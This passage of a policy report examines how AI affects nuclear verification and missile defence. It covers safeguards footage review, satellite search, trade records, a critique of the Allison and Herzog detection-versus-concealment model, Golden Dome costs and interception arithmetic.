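The clearest measured gain from AI is in reviewing footage from cameras inside declared plants. Euratom inspectors, who check nuclear sites in the European Union alongside the IAEA, have to review thousands of hours of it. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool that the European Commission's scientists built for them. Over a six-month period, the tool cut the events that inspectors had to examine closely from 700 to 11. Euratom is now introducing it across the EU.

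*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) explains how the tool works. Plants differ greatly, and no ready-made model recognises the objects in them, so inspectors train a separate model for each camera and each area of interest. A general vision model turns every image into a compact description, which a small classifier uses to determine whether the image shows relevant activity. To reduce labelling work, the software selects the images whose labels would improve the model most, and copies the inspectors' labels for them to similar images.

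The Joint Research Centre writes that the tool still detects everything that matters, but it gives no figure for missed events. That figure is more important than the time saved. If one of the 689 events that inspectors no longer examine closely showed somebody removing material, the tool would have failed at its only purpose. The developers and inspectors tested it at length before introducing it, and inspectors still control the review.

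Reviewing the camera footage is also the easiest task in the field, since each camera covers a known place with a familiar routine. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a report on a January 2025 workshop with 30 outside experts, mentions gains from AI in reviewing footage and picking out relevant public documents. It also rules out using AI to replace inspectors and analysts or to recommend the agency's conclusions about a state.

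### Satellite images

Satellites can observe places no inspector has visited, and there are far more of them than there used to be. Shaw and colleagues count more than 8,000 belonging to SpaceX alone, compared with fewer than 500 operated by governments in the 1990s. Most of SpaceX's satellites are for communications, not imaging, but cheaper launches have helped imaging companies too. According to Austin Long's paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the US agency that analyses satellite images already uses machine learning for much of the first sorting, because people can't keep up with the volume.

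The best public measurements of a wide search come from looking for air-defence missile sites. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020) covers about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China, an area the size of Portugal, with only 16 sites. In an earlier test on the same area, a neural network cut the area people had to check to about 135 square kilometres. People could review the roughly 2,100 candidate locations in about 42 minutes, 81 times faster than searching by eye, though fewer than 1 candidate in 130 was a real site. The 2020 study used networks trained to recognise the parts of a site as well as the whole. Combining their results cut the error rate by more than 85% and still found all 16 sites.

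Missile sites are relatively easy for a model to find, because they look alike and the researchers had about 100 known examples from elsewhere in China to train on. There are far fewer examples of secret nuclear plants, and a new one may not look like earlier ones. Han, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation*, came closer to the problem of finding such plants by testing a model on images of well-known nuclear complexes. The model outlined most of the structures they were looking for, with some false positives. This would save analysts time in tracking changes at a known site, but it wouldn't show them what happens inside the buildings.

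### Trade records

A state that can't make everything it needs has to buy some of it abroad, and purchases leave records, as they did for the Khan network's customers. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) tested whether machine learning could find suspicious companies in public shipping data. The study started with companies known to have bought equipment for weapons programmes in one country, identified their foreign suppliers, and then looked for other companies that traded in a similar way.

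From more than four million records, their methods produced 50 new leads. Automating the preparation of the data saved hundreds of hours of work and helped them find twice as many high-risk companies as they had found by hand. During the two-year project the US government added at least ten of the companies to an export control list. (NTI's *Machine Learning Boosts Capacity to Expose Illicit Nuclear Trade, New Study Finds*, the announcement by one of the two organisations behind the project, puts it at "as many as ten".)

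The listings are good evidence because officials with their own sources took the findings seriously. But nobody knows how many guilty companies the search missed, and a lead is only a reason to investigate. The method finds companies that resemble known offenders, so it should work best against networks that repeat past behaviour and would reveal less about a state that makes its own equipment.

### The test-ban organisation's sensors

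The CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the treaty that bans nuclear tests, runs a worldwide network that detects vibrations in the ground and sea, low-frequency sound and radioactive particles. Its computers must work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. NET-VISA, an AI system for this task, uses the known probabilities of where events happen and how signals travel to search for the set of events that best explains the stations' recordings.

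Work on NET-VISA began in 2009, and since January 2018 it has run alongside the older software. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* (Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, 2023) found that adding it raised the number of events in one of the organisation's bulletins by about 4.6%. Most events are natural, so the increase measures sensitivity in general and doesn't mean that the network had been missing nuclear tests. Better sensors would mainly help with very small explosions. By the time a state carries out a test, it usually has enough material for a weapon, so detecting the test confirms a programme that other methods should have found years earlier.

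### A model of the race

These results show AI helping people search, but not whether detection will stay ahead of concealment. Allison and Herzog explore that question with a mathematical model, which they present as a way to structure the problem rather than as a forecast. Its main quantities are abstract scores without units.

One score, *P*, stands for how well technology helps a state avoid detection. The other, *D*, stands for how well the rest of the world can detect a programme. The difference between them is the Relative Advantage Index:

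RAI = *P* − *D*.

A positive RAI means that the state hiding a programme has the advantage. In 2025, the model's starting year, *P* is 20 and *D* is 50, so detection leads by 30 points.

Concealment then grows along an S-shaped curve:

*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5 exp(−*gt*)),

where *t* is the number of years since 2025, exp(*x*) means e to the power *x*, and *g* sets the speed. Growth is nearly exponential at first and levels off towards 120, a ceiling that stands for limits on material and equipment. Allison and Herzog consider three speeds:

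- In the slow case ("Limited AI"), *g* is 0.23, which without the ceiling would double *P* every three years. AI levels off at about the ability of a capable graduate student.
- In the medium case ("Disruptive AI"), *g* is 0.33, for a doubling about every 25 months.
- In the fast case ("Transformative AI"), *g* is 1.19, for a doubling every seven months, the pace at which some AI capabilities were improving in 2025.

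Detection improves in steps because governments and international bodies have tended to upgrade it after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme or the Khan network. In the ordinary path, *D* rises by 5 points in year 3 and by 4 in year 7. Allison and Herzog compare these increases with the earlier gains from swipe sampling at nuclear sites and the routine use of sharp satellite images.

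The gap between the scores determines the chance of detecting an attempt:

Pr(detection) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4 × RAI)).

When the scores are equal, the chance is 55%. It never falls below 10%, because a secret could always come out.

States start secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. Allison and Herzog get this figure by giving about ten technically advanced states a 0.5% chance each. They check it against history: since 1991 the world has uncovered four clear secret efforts, two of which began earlier, and two in 34 years is about 0.06 a year. The expected number of undetected attempts in ten years is then

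*R*(10) = ∫₀¹⁰ 0.05 × [1 − Pr(detection)] d*t*.

The integral multiplies the rate of attempts by the chance that each goes undetected and sums the result over the decade. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − exp(−*R*).

### The baseline, year by year

In the slow case, concealment overtakes detection when *P* reaches 55, the level of *D* after its first upgrade. Setting 120 / (1 + 5 exp(−0.23*t*)) equal to 55 gives exp(−0.23*t*) = 0.236, so *t* is about 6.3 years.

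| Year | Concealment (*P*) | Detection (*D*) | RAI | Chance that an attempt escapes detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | −30 | less than 0.001% |
| 3 | 34 | 55 | −21 | 0.02% |
| 6 | 53 | 55 | −2 | 29% |
| 7 | 60 | 59 | +1 | 54% |
| 8 | 67 | 59 | +8 | 86% |
| 10 | 80 | 59 | +21 | 90% |

The second upgrade arrives in year 7, too late to restore the lead. Within about three years, detection goes from nearly certain to unlikely. Allison and Herzog put the expected number of undetected attempts over the decade at 0.17, which means a 16% chance of at least one.

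### Investment and opportunism

Allison and Herzog next add a "moonshot", a large early investment in detection. *D* rises by 12 points in year 1, 10 in year 3 and 10 in year 6, reaching 82. Combining different sensors better also makes detection respond more sharply to the gap, so they change the 0.4 in the formula to 0.6.

They then let states seize the opportunity. When concealment is far enough ahead, more governments might start secret programmes, either because they expect to get away with it or because they fear that a rival will. The rate of attempts becomes

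λ = 0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + exp(−0.1 × (RAI − 40)))],

which can rise to four times its original level. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years.

| AI progress | Ordinary detection | Early investment | Ordinary detection, with opportunism | Early investment, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
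| Fast | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Investment removes almost all the risk in the slow case, half of it in the medium case, and very little in the fast case. If states also become opportunistic, fast progress leads to 1.44 expected undetected attempts, or a 76% chance of at least one. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI advances this quickly, better detectors won't be enough. Governments would gain more by controlling the spread of the technology, such as through export controls and limits on access to model weights, and by giving states fewer reasons to want nuclear weapons.

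### What drives the results

Without opportunism, states make an average of 0.05 attempts a year in the model and at least 10% are detected, so the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years can't exceed 0.05 × 10 × 0.9 = 0.45. The fast case, at 0.40, is already close to this maximum, so it looks only a little over twice as bad as the slow case, even though detection has almost completely failed for nine of the ten years. With opportunism, the maximum is 1.8.

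Detection collapses so quickly once concealment catches up that the results depend almost entirely on when that happens. Investment is valuable because it delays that point. Each year after it adds about 0.045 undetected attempts. The slow case has 3.7 such years, which gives 0.17 undetected attempts, and the fast case has 8.9, which gives 0.40.

| AI progress | Overtaking with ordinary detection | Overtaking with early investment | Delay |
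|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | year 6.3 | year 10.3 | 4 years |
| Medium | year 4.4 | year 7.2 | nearly 3 years |
| Fast | year 1.1 | year 1.4 | 4 months |

The near-zero risk in the slow case is therefore partly a result of ending the calculation at ten years. Allison and Herzog correctly write that, with the investment, detectors stay ahead for the decade, but they also give the time of overtaking as infinite. Concealment would actually overtake detection about four months after the decade ends, because detection stops rising at 82 while concealment continues towards 120. Over 20 years, the expected number of undetected attempts would rise from 0.003 to about 0.43.

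Investment fails in the fast case because the model assumes that faster AI speeds up concealment but doesn't change the size or timing of gains in detection. Concealment reaches 105 by year 3, and no later step in the plan can catch up. This result doesn't show that detection would lose if both sides used AI, because the model doesn't include that case.

The speed of concealment in the fast case is also hard to justify. Allison and Herzog base it on how quickly AI models improve at intellectual tasks. A better model might shorten design work, but that doesn't make a plant smaller or reduce what it gives off. If the physical signs of making fissile material change slowly, *P* should rise much more slowly than AI ability does. But AI models have already passed the level at which the slow case assumes they stop improving, so expecting AI to stall can't justify that case.

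### Errors in the equations

Several statements in the article don't match its formulas. Equation 2, its first formula for detection, has the opposite sign from equation 5, the version given above. As printed, equation 2 would make detection more likely as concealment improves, and would put today's chance of catching a programme near zero. The appendix repeats the sign in equation 2, but the published results fit equation 5, so the difference is probably a misprint.

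Equation 6, the formula for opportunism, has a similar problem. According to the text, the rate of attempts doubles when concealment is about 45 points ahead, but in the formula it doubles at about 33 points and nearly triples by 45. With ordinary detection, equation 6 as printed gives about 0.19, 0.42 and 1.34 undetected attempts for the three speeds, instead of the reported 0.17, 0.36 and 1.44. The simulations may have used a slightly different formula. The ranking of the cases is the same with either set of figures.

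Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fast cases, but this doesn't match their formula. In the formula, risk is proportional to the chance of escaping detection, which would fall only from 90% to 85%, so the risk would fall by less than 6%. Raising the minimum is still worthwhile, but a small increase would reduce the risk much less than they suggest.

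The starting point also favours detection. Allison and Herzog chose the steepness of the curve to match a 90% chance of detection, the IAEA's target for spotting a large diversion of material. But with detection 30 points ahead, the formula makes it almost certain that someone will catch any attempt. Their historical check on the rate of attempts counts only discovered programmes, so it can't show how many escaped notice. The model treats each attempt as either found or missed, although it matters a great deal whether other governments find a programme in its first year or its tenth.

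### If AI speeds up detection too

Allison and Herzog accept that AI might greatly improve surveillance, and their investment plan includes AI tools, but they expect AI to help concealment more. They argue that companies improve general-purpose models for commercial reasons, while detectors are specialised equipment that depends on public money. But analysts can use general-purpose models too, and companies sell satellite images and trade data, so detection doesn't depend only on public money.

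To see how much this matters, suppose that detection in the same equations follows the same kind of curve as concealment, starting at 50 and rising towards 120. If detection grows as quickly as concealment does in the fast case, concealment never overtakes it, and the expected number of undetected attempts falls from 0.40 to about 0.13. If detection grows half as quickly, concealment moves ahead after about two years, but never by more than about 9 points, and the expected number is about 0.28. With opportunism, that rises to about 0.31, compared with 1.44 in the published version.

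Like the originals, these figures are not forecasts. They depend on detection eventually being able to match concealment, and nobody knows whether it can. But they show that the most alarming result comes from assuming that AI speeds up only concealment. In the model, if AI helps detection even half as much as it helps concealment, the gap between them stays too small to tempt many new states.

By contrast, the interviews by Shaw and colleagues suggest that new technology is undermining long-held assumptions, including confidence that secret programmes can be found. This is a judgement by people with relevant experience, but it doesn't show how much detection has weakened or which technology is responsible.

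### Slow adoption

Detection tools help only once inspectors use them, which can take many years. Ronan Le Bras, a scientist at the test-ban organisation, wrote in 2019 that NET-VISA would replace the older software "if sufficient confidence is established". CTBTO's *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (2023) still described it as on its way to full use, 14 years after the project began. The organisation has good reason to be cautious, because governments may have to act on what it reports. But in the fast case, concealment overtakes detection in about one year.

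Money is another constraint. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* includes AI tools among the capabilities for which the agency needs resources. Arterburn and colleagues found that limited resources and bureaucracy also kept the agency from using more kinds of public data. Allison and Herzog want governments, inspectors and technology companies to set up a joint programme that would offer prizes and grants, build new sensors with companies and put promising ones into service quickly. They argue that getting an upgrade two years earlier can reduce risk more than doubling its size. This is true in their fast case, because an upgrade after the overtaking comes too late. But moving the second step of the investment plan from year 3 to year 1 would delay the overtaking by only about three months.

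Shaw and colleagues propose in a November 2025 report that the US Congress set up a national commission on innovation in nuclear security and create new ways for the government to work with leading technology companies. They think AI could help with arms control and non-proliferation, and make warning of attack more reliable. A commission could direct money towards neglected tools, but it wouldn't by itself make an international agency adopt them sooner.

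### Secrecy and false alarms

Secrecy makes good detectors harder to build. Inspectors must protect what they learn inside a plant, so they can't simply send footage to an AI company. The Joint Research Centre had to develop its camera tool under strict limits on data for the same reason. Intelligence agencies guard their images and sources even more closely, so the best examples of secret programmes may never reach the people who train the models. The experts at the IAEA's workshop suggested using artificial training data, but advised checking whether it helps in real conditions. They also suggested that the agency develop its own tests for satellite image analysis.

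False alarms are a larger problem here than in most uses of AI, because real secret programmes are rare. If a system searches a whole country, most of what it flags will be innocent, as with a classifier that looks for dangerous conversations. An analyst can dismiss a harmless building in seconds, but a mistaken accusation against a government can lead to sanctions or war. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over weapons programmes that no longer existed. The IAEA's workshop also warned that language models give plausible but false answers, which is a good reason to have a person check the original evidence.

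The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, discussed such problems with more than 60 specialists in February 2026. Its report the following month proposes that the US government start with uses where mistakes do less harm, such as sorting images, spotting anomalies and supporting some kinds of verification. It also proposes testing each system before use to see how prone it is to false alarms and deception, and how well people work with it. The report warns against gradually extending a tool from supporting analysts to more sensitive decisions without a new review. This matters for satellite analysis because software that looks for secret plants could also help locate another state's deployed weapons. The proposals are options for discussion, and participants did not have to endorse them.

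### Consent to inspections

Even an excellent detector usually provides only grounds for suspicion. Inspectors then have to visit the site, and the state can refuse to let them in. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* explains that the IAEA has very limited means of checking a suspected undeclared plant in states without the Additional Protocol, so it doesn't report that these states have no undeclared plants.

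A state can also stop cooperating after it has agreed to inspections. According to Global Issues' *IAEA chief urges countries to recommit to nuclear non-proliferation* (2025), the IAEA had to negotiate an agreement with Iran in September 2025 to resume safeguards there. When inspectors lose access, AI can't analyse new camera footage or measurements from inside the plants. Satellites and trade records can fill part of the gap, but they can't account for material inside a building. A refusal may arouse suspicion, and other governments then have to decide whether that is enough to act on.

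## Larger arsenals, missile defence and surviving an attack

Inspectors and intelligence agencies try to keep more countries from building nuclear weapons, but they can't stop the nine states that already have them from building more. AI could make those arsenals larger, or more tempting to use, without any new physics. It could also help people intercept an attack or survive one.

### Factories that build factories

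In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could make industry grow far faster than it ever has. Machines have always needed people to work alongside them, so labour shortages have eventually limited output. If AI and dexterous robots could do almost all skilled work, factories could build more factories, and industry could double many times over.

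They estimate the speed in two ways. In the first, automated factories take two years to copy themselves and devote 75% of their capacity to doing so, which doubles their number about every two and a half years. The second is based on wages. A robot that works almost without a break might replace $250,000 of labour a year, cost $100,000 to buy and need $25,000 a year to run. It would pay for itself in less than six months, and the owner could then buy another.

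At the first pace, industry would grow tenfold in about eight years and a thousandfold in about 25. If it doubled every six months, tenfold growth would take less than two years and thousandfold growth about five. MacAskill and Moorhouse think nuclear arsenals could grow by a similar factor. They point out that the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s.

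The argument assumes that robots will become good enough, that energy and materials won't run short, and that governments will spend the new capacity on weapons. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to an extremely drunk person's, though they expected rapid improvement. Their case on energy is stronger, because sunlight falling on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times the energy people use now.

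The most doubtful assumption is that governments would build more weapons if they could afford more. The world has far fewer warheads than at the height of the Cold War, although its economy has more than doubled since then. Rich nuclear states could already afford many more weapons, but extra warheads add little once a state can destroy its enemy's cities. Cheaper production would matter more to a poor nuclear state like North Korea, or to any state with a new reason to build, which a rival's missile defence could provide.

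### AI-enabled superweapons

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are more concerned that AI could give one country a sudden military lead. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower its rivals by non-nuclear means, such as new kinds of drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, though the rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would go further and remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. A state might achieve it by tracking every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by building a missile defence that nothing could get through.

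This assumes that AI will produce such breakthroughs and that one country will have them well before the others. Experts disagree about both assumptions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes one school that expects the first state with superintelligence to be able to neutralise its opponents easily. Another expects AI to replace much human work but not to produce military technology that lets one state prevail over all others.

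Most weapons that would give a strategic monopoly are large systems, not single inventions. AI might design a network for tracking submarines in a week, but people would still have to build it, deploy it and trust it without having tested it in a war. The lead would therefore have to last through years of construction, unless AI sped that up too.

Rivals might act long before then. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They expect states that fear a rival's AI project to threaten to sabotage it.

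### The arithmetic of interception

Countries have been trying to build a missile defence for decades, so it is easier to assess than the other proposed superweapons. An interceptor is usually a rocket that destroys a warhead by colliding with it. Suppose each interceptor has a chance *r* of hitting, and the defender fires *n* of them at each of *N* warheads. If the misses are independent, the chance of stopping every warhead is

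(1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ)ᴺ.

If *r* is 90% and *n* is 2, both interceptors miss a given warhead 1% of the time. In an attack with 100 warheads, the chance of stopping them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and on average one gets through. One warhead exploding over a major American city could kill a million people, according to the American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised February 2025).

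Russia could launch far more than a hundred warheads in an all-out attack. A single Russian submarine could launch about a hundred without its government's permission, according to *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026). The table shows how the result changes with the defender's resources and the attacker's tactics.

| Defence against 100 warheads, with interceptors that hit 90% of the time | Interceptors used | Chance of stopping all 100 | Warheads expected to get through |
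|---|---|---|---|
| One interceptor per warhead | 100 | 0.003% | 10 |
| Two per warhead | 200 | 37% | 1 |
| Four per warhead | 400 | 99% | 0.01 |
| Two per warhead, with a 1% chance of a shared failure | 200 | 13% | 2 |
| Four per warhead, with a 1% chance of a shared failure | 400 | 36% | 1 |
| Two per object, with nine perfect decoys per warhead | 2,000 | 37% | 1 |
| One per object until they run out, with the same decoys | 200 | practically 0 | 82 |

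In a shared failure, every interceptor aimed at a warhead misses for the same reason, such as sensors mistaking the warhead for debris. If each of 100 warheads has an independent 1% chance of such a failure, the chance of stopping all of them can't exceed 37%, even with unlimited interceptors. The American Physical Society warns that extra shots don't help if the interceptors share a design flaw or if the defender can't tell which object is the warhead.

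Decoys work because a warhead spends most of its flight in space, where there is no air to slow light objects. A balloon can therefore travel alongside a heavy warhead until both re-enter the atmosphere. If the defender can't tell them apart, it has to shoot at everything or let some warheads through.

The price of missiles matters too. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) uses a Cold War measure, the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out each weapon the other adds. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender must spend more than the attacker. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price doesn't change, the defender appears to have the advantage. But if each missile came with nine decoys and the defender fired two interceptors at each of the ten objects, stopping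 a $1 million missile would cost $2 million. If AI also made missiles cheaper, the defender's disadvantage would grow.

### What the tests have shown

The United States has one system for protecting its mainland from intercontinental missiles. Its 44 interceptors, based in Alaska and California, are designed to hit warheads in space. The American Physical Society reports that the system hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. The tests were easier than a real attack would be. Only two used targets that imitated the warheads of intercontinental missiles, and in every successful test the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. The system has never faced several missiles at once, and no test up to 2021 included complex decoys.

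An interceptor that hits 55% of the time can still be useful if the defender fires several at each warhead. Firing four at each of ten warheads would stop all ten about 66% of the time, if the failures were independent. But this would use 40 of the 44 interceptors, so a few good decoys would exhaust the supply.

The study concludes that American defences against such missiles have little capability now and will probably have little for the next 15 years. But the Pentagon's testing office says the system has shown it can defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. Both judgements can be right, because North Korea is working on better countermeasures.

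Recent successes against shorter-range missiles don't show that defence against a nuclear attack is possible. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, and roughly half failed on their own. Israeli and American defences stopped an estimated 60 to 80% of the rest, and about ten warheads hit their targets. The damage was minimal because the warheads were conventional and struck mostly air bases. If even one of those ten had been nuclear and had exploded over a city, the result would have been a disaster.

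### Intercepting missiles at launch

A defender can avoid most decoys by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases its warheads. This "boost phase" lasts only three to five minutes, and interceptors on land, ships or aircraft can rarely get close enough in time. Interceptors in low orbit pass over every launch site, but each is within reach of a given site only briefly, so nearly all of them are out of range when a missile takes off.

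The American Physical Society calculates that defending against a single North Korean solid-fuel missile would take at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit. Defending against ten launched together would take about 16,000. Liquid-fuel missiles burn for longer, so stopping them would take a quarter as many interceptors.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for American lawmakers, reached a similar result for a different design, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). Engaging ten missiles launched almost together would take 7,800 satellites at $22 million each. Air drag at their low altitude would limit each satellite's life to five years, so the United States would have to launch nearly 1,600 replacements every year. The system would cost about $720 billion over 20 years, or $72 billion for each missile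 it could engage at once.

Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who suggests that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. That would be less of an advantage in orbit than it sounds, because a defender would need hundreds or even thousands per missile just to have one close enough to intercept it. The defender would need fewer if the enemy launched from places far apart or at different times, but the enemy chooses when to launch.

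Suppose an enemy can add a missile for $50 million. At CBO's ratio of 780 satellites per missile, the defender would spend less than the enemy only if each satellite cost less than about $64,000, about 1/340 of what CBO assumes. A tenfold cut in cost would still leave each satellite about 34 times too expensive.

### What better software could change

The American Physical Society thinks machine learning might help a defender work out a missile's path faster and decide sooner whether to fire, although nobody has measured by how much. Seconds matter in the boost phase. In one case in the society's study, allowing 30 seconds for a decision cut the interceptors' reach by about 120 kilometres. Software could also combine data from different sensors, which the present American system does poorly, and help engineers find design flaws before a test.

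But software can't make a missile burn for longer, keep a satellite above one spot in low orbit, or distinguish two objects that look the same to every sensor. Current interceptors detect a warhead only as a point of light until the last few seconds, which leaves little for an AI to analyse. Training data is also scarce, because countries don't share their decoys with their enemies and the United States has carried out only 20 interception tests in 25 years.

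AI would therefore help missile defence more by making hardware much cheaper than by aiming it better.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a defence against missiles of all kinds from any adversary, a programme now called Golden Dome. In May 2025 he said it would cost $175 billion and take three years. The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, has since raised the figure to $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system meeting the order's requirements would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that even this system would probably fail to stop an all-out attack.

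The gap between the estimates may mean that the government plans something smaller. Lamb and Grego report that the programme will first concentrate on defending against a strike on American leaders or an attack by a new missile power. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) describes a Senate hearing on 29 September 2026 at which Senator Angus King concluded that nationwide coverage was "not in the cards" and asked who would be protected. CBO had received its first briefing from the programme only five days before the hearing. Nearly all the programme's money has come through a special budget procedure that the majority party can use without the other party's votes. In August, Guetlein warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made its funding a priority.

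Lamb and Grego see no prospect of a successful defence against a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. They also led the American Physical Society's study, so their article isn't independent support for it. But supporters of missile defence agree that current defences are weak. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, calls American defences against advanced Chinese and Russian missiles extremely limited and blames decades of inconsistent funding and priorities. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Defending America*, quotes a bipartisan commission's view that the United States has chosen not to defend its territory against major powers.

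The United States has already spent more than $400 billion on missile defence. More consistent funding might have produced more and better interceptors, but it would not have changed the number of satellites needed to reach a missile in its first few minutes of flight.

### Why a good defence can be dangerous

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. A defence can threaten that ability even if it could never stop a full-scale attack.

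Suppose a country has 300 warheads, and its rival can fire two independent interceptors at each one, each with a 90% chance of hitting. If the country launches all its warheads, the rival has only a 5% chance of stopping them all. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 95% of the warheads, only 15 are left, and the rival's chance of stopping them all rises to 86%. The defence is therefore much more useful to the side that attacks first.

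The country with 300 warheads can work this out too. It may build more, put its missiles on higher alert or plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, which makes accidental war more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a leading power might strike first because it expects its rivals to develop effective defences of their own.

The American Physical Society observes that a missile defence protects decisively only once it is nearly perfect, but affects the arms race immediately. The interceptors that the United States plans to have could greatly outnumber the Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike, which gives China a reason to expand its arsenal. Russia has developed several new weapons to get past American defences. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences by treaty in 1972 to avoid this kind of race, but the United States withdrew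 in 2002.

A small defence might still stop an accidental launch or an attack by a country with only a few missiles. The American Physical Society acknowledges that some people also see value in it for deterrence and bargaining. But other countries can't be sure that it will stay small. In 2016 the US Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the attacks that American defences should counter.

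### If one country leads in AI

Pimpale argues that a large lead in AI could let one country disarm another. For a first strike to succeed, the attacker would have to prevent the other country from launching on warning of the attack, find and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its missiles in silos, intercept whatever survived, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. In his view, cost has been a bigger obstacle than physics. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the leading country's costs for military hardware tenfold. That country could then afford satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might weaken the taboo.

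Pimpale's own evidence supports a smaller saving. He cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and administration, which are mostly intellectual work, make up between 49% and 69% of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, the cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to fall by about 70 to 80%. Pimpale expects part of that fall, since many components are expensive mainly because of their own design and testing. He says his forecast doesn't depend on better robots, but a tenfold reduction would be much easier to believe with them.

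At CBO's ratio of interceptors to missiles, 50,000 interceptors in orbit could engage only about 64 missiles launched together. That might be enough for the missiles that survived a very successful first strike, but not a mediocre one.

An attacker would also have to trust several new systems to work together the first time. If the five technical tasks were independent and each had a 90% chance of success, all five would succeed only 59% of the time. A good missile defence could make up for some failures elsewhere, but a single submarine that the attacker missed can carry enough warheads to overwhelm it. A cautious government wouldn't take that risk, although a desperate or overconfident one might.

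Rivals would also see the satellites going up and have years to respond. They could build more missiles, sabotage the leader's AI projects or seek a treaty. Pimpale doubts these responses would be enough. Each new missile might cost a rival more than countering it would cost the leader, sabotage would work only if it came early, and the leader would have little reason to sign a treaty that removed its advantage.

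A reader commenting on the article argues that the greater danger comes before anyone builds these systems. Once governments believe that a disarming strike will become possible, the reader says, they will shorten their decision times and rely more on launching at the first warning. Pimpale accepts that policy would change early. The reader's argument is easier to defend than Pimpale's forecast, because it doesn't require the technology to work.

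### Weapons that don't arrive by ballistic missile

Even a perfect defence against ballistic missiles would not stop nuclear-armed cruise missiles or underwater drones, which the American Physical Society lists among the weapons that could go around it. CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense* estimates that the cheapest systems for defending the mainland United States against cruise missiles would cost about $75 billion to $180 billion over 20 years. Existing technology could shoot the missiles down, but the defender would have very little time to tell them from the many civilian aircraft nearby. AI could speed up that identification, but a mistake could lead the defender to shoot down an airliner.

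A small group is more likely to deliver a nuclear weapon by vehicle or ship than by missile. The best defence is to guard fissile material so that the group never gets a bomb. Police and intelligence services can also look for the people involved, and radiation detectors at ports and borders might find the weapon. If investigators could trace the material to the country that produced it, governments would have another reason to keep it secure. AI could help sort the detectors' alarms, as it already helps sort satellite images.

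### Shelter, warning and food

Taking shelter is the simplest of the measures that save lives however a bomb is delivered. Fallout is most dangerous at first. As a rule of thumb, its radiation weakens tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two days it is about a hundredth as strong as it was after one hour. A basement or the middle of a large building can cut the dose to a tenth or less of what it would be outdoors, but shelter protects people close to the explosion much less.

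People also need to know when to take cover. An intercontinental missile takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston, and sensors can detect the launch within about a minute. Pimpale notes that a missile from a submarine could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. AI could speed up the first warning, though people would learn to ignore warnings after false alarms. A false alarm that sends people to their basements is still far less serious than one that leads a government to retaliate. After an explosion, AI could combine weather forecasts with radiation readings to tell each district whether to stay inside or leave.

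After a large nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests, an effect called nuclear winter. The resulting hunger might kill people far from any explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with today's arsenals, but much more likely if arsenals grow by orders of magnitude. The American Physical Society seems more worried about present weapons. Citing climate research, it writes that several large explosions over cities would be a catastrophe for all humanity.

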